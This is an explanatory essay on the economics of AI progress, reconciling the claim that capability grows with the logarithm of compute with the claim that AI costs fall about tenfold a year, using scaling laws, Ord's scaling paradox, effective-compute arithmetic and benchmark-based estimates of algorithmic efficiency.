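# Logarithmic returns to compute and tenfold yearly falls in the cost of AI: how the two claims fit together and which factor drives progress

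## Two claims about AI progress

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) often make two claims about its economics. One is that an AI model's ability rises only with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each equal gain costs several times as much as the last. The other is that the cost of any given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made both claims in his short essay *Three Observations* (February 2025).

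Altman writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly computation and data. He adds that more spending can apparently keep producing predictable gains without limit. He bases this on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the resources used. He also writes that the cost of AI falls about 10x every 12 months. As an example, he says the price per token (a word or fragment of a word, the unit in which AI companies bill) dropped about 150x between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and its GPT-4o in mid-2024. For comparison, he cites Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, which he takes as a doubling every 18 months.

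Altman's remaining observation is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". An exponential quantity grows by the same factor at every step, as in 10, 100, 1,000. A super-exponential one grows by a rising factor, as in 10, 1,000, 1,000,000. The claim matters because if each step of intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before, cost must eventually overtake value unless value grows at least as fast. Altman concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. He supports the claim about cost with a price comparison and the claim about logarithms with the scaling laws, but he offers no evidence for the claim about value.

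### The basic terms

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives rough training figures for three successive OpenAI models: 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before, or nearly two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

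A model learns during training, when a computer adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The developer pays for training before the model has any customers. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Inference means running the finished model to get answers, and its cost recurs with every answer. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that one OpenAI model from January 2025 needed about 30 cents of inference per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can score a model, and consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

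A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. A capability index avoids this problem by estimating one score from many benchmarks. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks and infers the difficulty of each from the results of models that have taken several. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The frontier is the highest score that any model has reached by a given date, and Epoch AI's figures show it rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

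That leaves the logarithm. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise ten to get it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 10,000 is 4. Multiplying the number by ten adds one to its logarithm. Amodei offers an invented example of what this means for AI: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. His numbers fit a simple formula:

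score = 20 × (log₁₀ of the cost in dollars − 5)

Each doubling of the budget here adds about six percentage points, but doubling requires another $10 million when the budget is $10 million and another $100 million when it is $100 million.

### Yearly factors and halving times

Some authors report a falling cost as a yearly factor, others as a halving time or a percentage per quarter, and the same trend can look quite different in each form. If a cost falls by a factor F each year, then after t years it stands at 1/Fᵗ of its starting value. Setting that equal to one half and solving for t gives the conversion:

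halving time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log F

If the cost falls tenfold a year, it halves every 12 × 0.301 ÷ 1 = 3.6 months. If it falls threefold a year, it halves every 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.477 = 7.6 months. Conversely, a cost that halves every h months falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year.

| Fall in cost per year | Halving time | Fall over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Moore's law, on Altman's figure) | 18 months | 10-fold |
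| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 243-fold |
| 4-fold | 6 months | about 1,000-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 100,000-fold |

A tenfold yearly fall in cost does in one year what Moore's law does in five. Small differences in the yearly factor also compound into large ones. After five years, yearly factors of three and four give totals that differ by a factor of about four.

Altman's own example does not fit his rule when the price fall is converted to a yearly rate. In *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, Andrew Ng (2024) tracked the same two models, using a blended price that assumes 80% of tokens are input and 20% are output. GPT-4 cost $36 per million tokens at its release in March 2023. Seventeen months later, a price cut brought GPT-4o from its initial $7 down to $4. The fall from $36 to $4 is ninefold, or about 4.7-fold a year.

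The figure of 150 probably comes from a different model, GPT-4o mini, a much cheaper sibling of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in July 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-4o mini*, lists its price as 15 cents per million tokens in and 60 cents per million out, which comes to 24 cents at Ng's blend. The earlier price of $36 is exactly 150 times that. A 150-fold fall over 16 months would be more than 40-fold a year. It is also doubtful that the comparison holds the level of AI constant, since the benchmark results that Willison mentions compare GPT-4o mini with rival companies' cheap models, not with GPT-4. So the example gives half of Altman's rate on one reading and four times his rate on the other. The rule itself has better support than the example, since Roodman and Bye find that the price of reaching a set benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year.

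### Why the claims seem to clash

Taken alone, the logarithmic claim suggests stagnation. Forethought notes that computer scientists usually regard a problem as intractable, at least with the current method, when linear gains require exponentially growing resources, and that in most areas of life 70 times the resources should bring much more than a perceptible improvement. On Amodei's invented numbers, a developer who has spent $100 million to score 60% must spend $1 billion to score 80%, so the money eventually runs out. The claim about falling costs suggests explosive progress instead, since five years of tenfold falls would turn a $1 million job into a $10 one. It is not obvious how both claims can describe the same technology. If ability is getting cheaper that fast, it seems odd that the next step should need ten times the budget, and it is unclear what exactly has become cheaper.

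### Four meanings of "cost"

Part of the difficulty is that "cost", in the claim that the cost of AI falls tenfold a year, could mean the price customers pay, the cost of running a model, the compute needed to train a model of a given level, or the compute needed to train a new best model. These don't necessarily change together.

Altman's example is a price, and prices reflect competition and the seller's profit goals as well as technology. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company cut the price of its model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. It also reports that recent engineering work had lowered the cost of serving its models by 20%. That saving reduces the cost by a factor of only 1.25, while the price of Luna fell by a factor of five. Other savings may explain the rest of the Luna cut, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower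 profit margin; an outsider cannot tell. Ng points to one way prices can fall without any technical advance. When a developer lets anyone download a model, other companies can sell access to it without having to recoup the development cost.

A lower unit price also does not guarantee a lower bill. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman in July 2025 as expecting to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter". Less than a year later, Morales (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*, reported his concern about how much customers were spending on tokens. The two statements are consistent because a bill is price times quantity, and Altman had predicted in *Three Observations* that lower prices would lead to much more use.

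The cost of running a model is what the provider spends on chips and electricity to produce an answer. It depends on the expense of each token and also on how many tokens the answer takes, and a price per token reveals nothing about the number. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a case from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. To reach about 27% accuracy, OpenAI's o4-mini needed some 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, yet Epoch AI puts the saving in money at only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token cost more. Anyone who had followed the price per token over those eight months would have seen it go up while the cost of the result went down. (Even the threefold figure rests on the prices that customers pay. It is a proxy for the provider's own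 spending, which outsiders seldom see.)

Changing only the software around a model can lower its running costs. OpenAI reports that better handling of context and retained reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a public set of puzzle tasks, ARC-AGI-3, from 13.3% to 38.3%, with one-sixth as many output tokens.

Training is a separate expense, and better methods reduce it. In Amodei's example, an improvement worth a factor of two in compute lets a developer train the 40% model for $5 million instead of $10 million, and the 60% model for $50 million instead of $100 million. He guesses that such gains come to about 4x a year, which would halve the cost every six months but is well short of tenfold. His guess is in dollars and may include the effect of newer chips, which make each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations. Savings from newer chips don't count as algorithmic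 progress, which usually means a fall in the training compute that a given capability requires.

Amodei observes that methods that make training cheaper tend to make inference cheaper too, and vice versa. He cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and sold for about a tenth of the price. But that fall in price is about 6.3-fold a year, while he guesses that training gets cheaper fourfold a year, so the fall in training cost can't be inferred directly from the fall in prices.

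Amodei's essay responded to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had reported training a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, for about $6 million. He accepts the figure but disputes the conclusions people drew from it. The $6 million paid for one training run and not for the research behind it, and press reports said DeepSeek had chips worth about $1 billion. He also judged that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, so the $6 million was the cost of catching up with a level others had already reached.

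The compute that goes into a new best model has risen instead, growing about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Amodei argues that more intelligent models are so valuable that companies use every gain in efficiency to train them and then raise the budget as well. He thinks it is a mistake to picture AI as "a single thing of constant quality" that uses fewer chips as it gets cheaper. Spending at his own company, Anthropic, fits his argument. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although these sums cover inference and research as well as training.

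Frontier progress is improvement in the best model a developer could build with a fixed amount of compute and no stronger model to learn from. The budgets of new best models do not measure this. Catch-up progress is a fall in the compute needed to match what an existing model can do. It is much easier to observe, because the level to be matched is already known and a latecomer like DeepSeek can study how others reached it.

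## What it means for returns to compute to be logarithmic

Returns to compute are logarithmic when every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to a score, whatever the starting level. With C for compute and S for the score:

S = a + b × log₁₀ C

Here b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. Amodei's invented coding scores follow this rule with b = 20. Reaching a score S requires compute C = 10^((S − a)/b), which grows exponentially with the score. The benefit of one more operation is inversely proportional to the compute already in use, so a developer with a hundred times the compute gains a hundredth as much from each extra operation.

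### The power laws for prediction error

The scaling laws that Altman cites have a different form. A language model trains by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how poor those predictions are. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They found that the loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is compute, when compute is well divided between model size and data.

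The relationship between loss and compute here is a power law with an exponent of −0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by a fixed factor of 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, whereas a logarithmic law would subtract a fixed amount. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

That famous million applies to the whole loss, including a part that no model can remove. Text is not fully predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero, though their formula has no term for this. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. They trained more than 400 models, in the work that led developers to train smaller models on more data, and fitted the formula

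loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They interpret the 1.69 as the entropy of natural text, meaning the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. Only the rest is reducible. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected floor is 1.82, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37.

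When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss falls as a single power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.155 on the original fit and 0.178 on the corrected one. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute, far less than a million times. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, show that the two laws are largely compatible. When they simulated models from the later formula at the small sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, left the same parameters out of the count, and fitted a curve with no floor, they roughly recovered the 2020 exponent.

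A power law with a small enough exponent is hard to distinguish from a logarithm, because C^(−α) is close to 1 − α ln C when α ln C is well below one. Over a hundredfold range of compute, an exponent of 0.05 gives 0.79 for the power law and 0.77 for the logarithmic approximation. With an exponent of 0.178, the values are 0.44 and 0.18, so the approximation fails.

| Compute | Error, exponent 0.05 | Gain from last tenfold step | Error, exponent 0.178 | Gain from last tenfold step |
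|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | 1.00 | |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

So "logarithmic" is a fair description of the total loss over a few orders of magnitude of compute, but it overstates the returns for the reducible loss, because each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third less than the one before.

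None of these exponents is a universal constant. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues becomes less accurate the further one extrapolates in compute. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues fitted their own models, which had up to 2.6 billion parameters, using a formula with a floor and two separate power-law terms.

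### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox*, his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws are bad news that people have mistaken for good news. His argument goes like this:

1. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it published charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for elite high-school students. The points lie close to a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic. Accuracy therefore rises with the logarithm of compute.
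2. It follows that equal gains in accuracy cost exponentially more compute, as is typical of brute force, where a program simply tries every possible solution.
3. The law of Kaplan and colleagues is milder, but not by enough. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often count such polynomial growth as tractable, but the powers they deal with are rarely above three.
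4. The later curve of Hoffmann and colleagues is worse still, since it bends away from a straight line even with both axes logarithmic.
5. Better algorithms do not help with this. If they cut the compute needed threefold each year, they lower the constant in front of the exponential and leave the exponential in place.

Ord concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". AI progress is impressive per year but not per unit of resources. He says the people who bet on scaling were impressed because a large company could still afford budgets thousands of times larger. In February 2026 he added, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that gains which depend on exponentially growing inputs cannot continue indefinitely.

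The step about Hoffmann and colleagues is the weakest. The total loss levels off near 1.7 or 1.8 however good the model becomes, and a floor like that produces just this kind of bend. On their text, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 3, because 1.5 is below the floor. That limit is a property of the text rather than a failure of learning. With the floor subtracted, the fitted line is straight again, and steeper than the one from 2020.

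### The choice of scale

The bigger problem with calling logarithmic returns "poor" is that capability has no natural unit. Squaring every model's score, or taking its logarithm, keeps the models in the same order but changes the shape of the curve of score against compute.

In Ord's example, a millionfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 6 to 3, which he calls a halving of inaccuracy. But the loss is itself a logarithm, so the same improvement raises the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 20, a factor of twenty. Defining capability as minus the logarithm of the reducible loss would make returns exactly logarithmic.

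Benchmark accuracy has a different defect, because it cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's o1 chart for inference, as Ord reads it in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), shows accuracy rising from about 20% to about 80% over a hundredfold increase in compute. Another hundredfold cannot add another 60 points. Ord presumes that the straight line is the middle of an S-curve. If the S-curve is the standard logistic one, the odds of a correct answer rise sixteenfold over the charted range, from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1. A further hundredfold increase in compute would raise the odds sixteenfold again, to 64 to 1, even though accuracy would rise only from 80% to 98.5%.

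The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this ceiling, but it is again a matter of convention whether ten points near 100 represent the same amount of ability as ten points near 150, because the spacing comes from the statistical model that merges the benchmarks. If the index rises with the logarithm of compute, then 10^(index/10) rises as a power of compute, and it ranks models equally well.

Measuring AI ability in units from outside AI, such as time, leaves less room for choice about the scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also charted time horizon against the money spent on each task. Ord examines these curves in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). For human engineers, the relation is a straight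 line because eight hours of work cost eight times as much as one. For AI agents, the horizon at first grows faster than the spending, so returns are increasing. After a point Ord calls the sweet spot, returns diminish until the curve is nearly flat.

By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. Spending per task rose about 25-fold while task length rose less than threefold, so each tenfold increase in spending roughly doubled the length. The returns are logarithmic if progress is measured in doublings of task length, but follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.3 if it is measured in hours.

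The best reply to Ord is that equal steps on an index may be worth increasing amounts of money. At $120 an hour, the human rate on METR's chart, going from one-hour to two-hour tasks adds $120 worth of work per task, and going from two hours to four adds $240. Altman's claim about the value of intelligence is a stronger version of the same reply. Forethought's essay acknowledges the possibility, and Ord remarks there that if financial returns grow faster than spending, one would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they can, which is what the industry looks like.

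But even if value keeps growing, scaling eventually becomes unprofitable if cost grows faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $100 million training run yields a model whose work is worth $10 billion, and that each tenfold increase in the budget doubles that value. A $1 billion run adds $10 billion of value, and a $10 billion run adds another $20 billion. A $100 billion run adds $40 billion more but costs an extra $90 billion, so the developer should not buy it. Returns that are poor in Ord's sense can therefore be very profitable for several tenfold increases before they become unprofitable.

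### Reinforcement learning and inference

OpenAI's o1 charts cover two uses of compute that the older scaling laws leave out. One is reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that has the model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to good answers. The other is inference, where the model can write a longer chain of thought before it answers.

Ord finds that accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of both RL and inference compute, but only half as steeply for RL. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to about 66%. Raising it from 20% to 80% therefore takes 10,000 times the RL compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute. This fits the training curve of o3, the successor to o1, where accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord then compares RL with pre-training, in what he calls an educated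 guess. Earlier estimates put a hundredfold increase in training compute on a par with a thousandfold increase in inference compute, so a gain the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times the RL compute.

Scaling up RL was still cheap at first, because RL spending started so small. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, a tenfold increase brings that to 10% and raises the whole training bill by about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. A small gain from each tenfold increase can be worthwhile while the increase adds little to the bill, which explains how Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) could judge that returns to RL looked better than returns to more pre-training. The same essay guesses that performance on practical tasks would keep rising with the logarithm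 of RL compute for at least two or three more orders of magnitude.

Ord was more pessimistic by October. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold step, and feared that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. The frontier has kept rising on the Epoch Capabilities Index since then, but we can't tell from the index how much of the rise is due to RL.

Ord worries that inference costs recur. In one of his examples, RL let models make use of chains of thought about 30 times as long as before. Training costs spread over more customers as use grows, but a chain 30 times as long costs 30 times as much on every question. Using METR's chart, Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour of human-equivalent work. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate. He rates this as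 moderate evidence and warns that METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates. His method probably also overstates the cost. He divides the spending allowed per task by the time horizon, although successes on tasks much longer than the horizon may use most of that allowance.

In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that the hardest new tasks need a great deal of inference, but doubted that they would stay expensive, because it estimated that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $500 two years later. Costs fall because smaller models learn to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, chains of thought get shorter, and chips get cheaper. Epoch AI added that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of these smaller models, and that the fall in cost may slow as models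 approach the smallest size that still works.

It also gives reasons to distrust the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes depend on a handful of points. In one published comparison, at much lower compute, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one. If a better method doubled the RL slope on the o1 chart, it would match the slope for inference, and the figure would fall from 10,000 to 100. That would also count against Ord's assumption in *The Scaling Paradox* that better algorithms change only the constant.

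Ord's and Epoch AI's figures for inference costs mostly apply to different customers. Ord's figures cover the best models at release, while Epoch AI's track the cost of a fixed level of ability over time. A customer who always wants the newest ability pays the release price every time, but one who can wait two years may pay a hundredth of that price for the same ability.

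## One equation for both claims

A developer can train a better model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Let C be the training compute and A the efficiency, meaning the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability has fallen since some reference date. The product A × C, called the effective compute, is the amount of compute needed to train an equally good model with the methods of the reference date. If A is 10, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model as good as one trained with the old methods on 10²⁶ FLOP.

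Putting effective compute into the logarithmic law in place of compute gives a single equation:

capability = k × ln(A × C) = k ln C + k ln A

The full equation also has a constant, which only sets the zero of the scale. ln is the natural logarithm, and k is the capability gained whenever effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. Tenfold growth adds k ln 10, or about 2.3k, whether it comes from A or C. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues model AI systems that speed up AI research, and they also assume that efficiency and training compute affect capability only through their product.

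The two claims about AI progress answer different questions about this equation. Someone who asks what a bigger budget would buy today holds A fixed and finds logarithmic returns. Someone who asks what today's ability will cost later holds capability fixed, and for that purpose the equation rearranges to

C = e^(capability ÷ k) ÷ A

If A grows tenfold a year, the compute needed for any fixed capability falls tenfold a year. At fixed compute, ln A grows by ln 10 a year, so capability rises by k ln 10 a year. Exponential improvement in efficiency therefore produces linear progress in capability, and both claims can be true at once.

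In Amodei's invented coding scores, going from 60% to 80% means raising the budget from $100 million to $1 billion. If efficiency grows tenfold over the next year, the 80% model will then cost $100 million, so a developer who could not afford to train it this year can do so next year on the same budget. Gaining another 20 points at that time will still take ten times the money.

Ord is right that better algorithms only lower the constant in front of the exponential, because in the equation A divides the exponential without changing its exponent. But if A itself grows exponentially with time, it can offset the exponential growth in cost needed for capability to rise linearly.

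This doesn't show that A grows tenfold a year, because Altman's tenfold is a fall in price and A concerns only training compute. A newsletter post from Epoch AI does give about tenfold as its author's best guess for A's yearly growth, but with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold.

### How long a thousandfold increase takes

Suppose a goal needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If efficiency grows by a factor a each year and compute by a factor c, the wait is

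years = ln 1,000 ÷ ln(a × c)

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and compute fourfold, effective compute grows 40-fold a year. A thousandfold increase then takes ln 1000 ÷ ln 40, or 6.91 ÷ 3.69, which is about 1.9 years. It would take 3 years with efficiency growth alone and about 5 with compute growth alone.

Fourfold is the low end of the four- to fivefold range that Epoch AI once recommended for compute growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, now reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold), or about 10,000-fold in all. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. The dashboard's figures for cost and chip performance roughly agree with this rate. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times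 as much chip performance each year, so compute should grow about 5.2-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in compute | Years to 1,000 times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 1.9 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | none | 3.0 |
| none | 4-fold | 5.0 |
| none | 5-fold | 4.3 |

So the newer figure hardly changes the answer when efficiency is growing too, and the growth rate of efficiency matters much more. If compute grows fivefold a year, the newsletter's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year for efficiency gives waits from 3 years down to 15 months. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts the growth of effective compute at about 15-fold a year, which would mean only threefold from efficiency and a wait of about 2.6 years.

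The two cases differ even more in cost than in time. If the cost of a training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it rises about ninefold over the 1.8 years of combined growth and more than 200-fold over the 4.3 years that compute alone would take.

It is hard to tell whether training compute is still growing fivefold a year, because that rate is a trend since 2020 and, as Cunningham and colleagues note, data since 2024 are scarce. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the newsletter post, capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Spending has kept rising, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI according to Epoch AI, but not all of it goes on training.

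### Fitting the equation to real models

Applying the equation to real cases requires a value for k and a record of how A has changed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated both in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

They began with capability. Their statistical model gives every AI model one capability number and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and predicts scores with the formula

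expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic S-curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and a fitting program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all of them together. An old model and a new one need not have taken the same benchmark, so long as other models connect them. Because the scale is arbitrary, the team pinned it to WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by giving that benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

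On this scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Capability plotted against time forms a roughly straight line, which the method does not force, because the fit used neither release dates nor compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same approach to newer data on a stretched scale. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched, so linear progress on the index can be exponential progress in the length of tasks.

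Next came the link to compute:

capability = k ln C + b

The slope k has the same meaning as before. The intercept b measures how capable a model is for a given amount of compute, which Ho and colleagues call its algorithmic quality, and b equals k ln A plus a constant.

Estimating k is difficult because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the slope of a line fitted to models from different years includes some of the gain from methods. Ho and colleagues therefore compared models within families that share methods and data but differ in size. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168. At that value, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.39 units of capability, which on WinoGrande multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5.

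Using k, they computed b for the other models by subtracting k ln C from each one's capability. They then measured how fast b rose among the models that set capability records. They excluded models trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, because the compute of the final run doesn't include the compute used for the larger model. The yearly rise, Δb, was 0.297. Since b is k ln A, a rise of Δb multiplies A by exp(Δb/k), and exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6. Their main estimate is therefore that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

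They repeated the calculation with the k of each family:

| Family that supplies k | k | Δb per year | Yearly efficiency gain, record-setting models | Yearly efficiency gain, models with the highest b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 8-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 30-fold |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6-fold | 9-fold |

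For LLaMA, 0.30 ÷ 0.18 is 1.67, and e^1.67 is about 5. The last column follows the models that were best for their compute, whether or not they set a capability record. With the statistical error included, the main estimate could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

### Why a lower k means faster efficiency growth

The spread in that table comes mostly from k. A lower k means that extra compute does less for capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed rise. It also means that matching a given rise in b with compute alone would take a larger multiple of compute. Both effects appear in one formula. If frontier capability rises by g a year and compute grows by a factor c, then

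yearly gain in A = exp(g ÷ k) ÷ c

The main estimates imply that c was about 4.5 for these models. With g at 0.55, a k of 0.20 gives 3.5-fold, 0.18 gives 4.7-fold and 0.12 gives 22-fold, close to the figures in the table. Lowering k by 40%, from 0.20 to 0.12, raises the result about sixfold because k is in the exponent. The result therefore depends heavily on whether LLaMA 3.1 is included in the average. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of its low slope but could not explain it, and they kept the family in because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

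They also estimated the yearly efficiency gain in other ways. Drawing one line through all models with known compute gives a k of 0.22 and a gain of only 2.7-fold a year (1.1 to 6.5). That k is probably too high, for the reason that led them to use families.

An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gives a rate of about 20-fold a year (7 to 40). At fixed compute, capability rises by an estimated 0.37 units a year, which implies a k of about 0.12. But compute and methods improved at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate by regression.

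The team also estimated progress directly, without assuming any value for k. For each of ten bands of capability, they found the first model to enter the band and then the later models that entered it with less compute than any before. The compute needed to reach a band fell by between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The team considers this method quite unreliable. One reason is the width of the bands. Each spans 0.3 units, which at a k of 0.168 corresponds to about a sixfold difference in compute, as much as the main estimate for a whole year of progress.

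Tenfold a year is within most of these ranges but above the main estimate. I would not rely on any single figure here, because twelve models from one company determine the main estimate.

The live index offers a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues take k to be about 6.5 index points. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, the frontier should have risen by 6.5 × ln 50, or about 25 points a year. It has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The LLaMA-based k, which converts to only about 4 or 5 index points, gives a closer prediction of 16 to 19 points a year. Either the true k is well below 6.5, or efficiency or compute has grown more slowly than assumed.

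Progress has not been perfectly linear either. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one change in slope, the change fell in April 2024, and the yearly rise in capability went from 0.35 units to 0.69. Because capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its slope means squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute, which goes from about 8 to about 60 if k is 0.168. Some of that jump may come from inference compute, which C leaves out and which reasoning models use heavily. The change may also be partly noise, since the same test found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

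### What the equation assumes

The equation reconciles the two claims only under four assumptions, and the tensions that remain between them arise where one of these fails.

One assumption is that the curves are parallel. If we plot capability against ln C for the methods of two years, the equation gives two straight lines with the same slope, so the newer methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Better methods might instead make the line steeper. Ho and colleagues give the example of compute requirements falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, and say they had too little data to test for this. If the line does get steeper, there is no single A, and a yearly rate measured on small models is weak evidence of the rate for large ones.

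The equation also assumes that efficiency depends only on the date. The table's three-year wait at constant compute relies on this assumption. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. If so, a developer that held its compute constant would gain efficiency more slowly and wait longer than three years.

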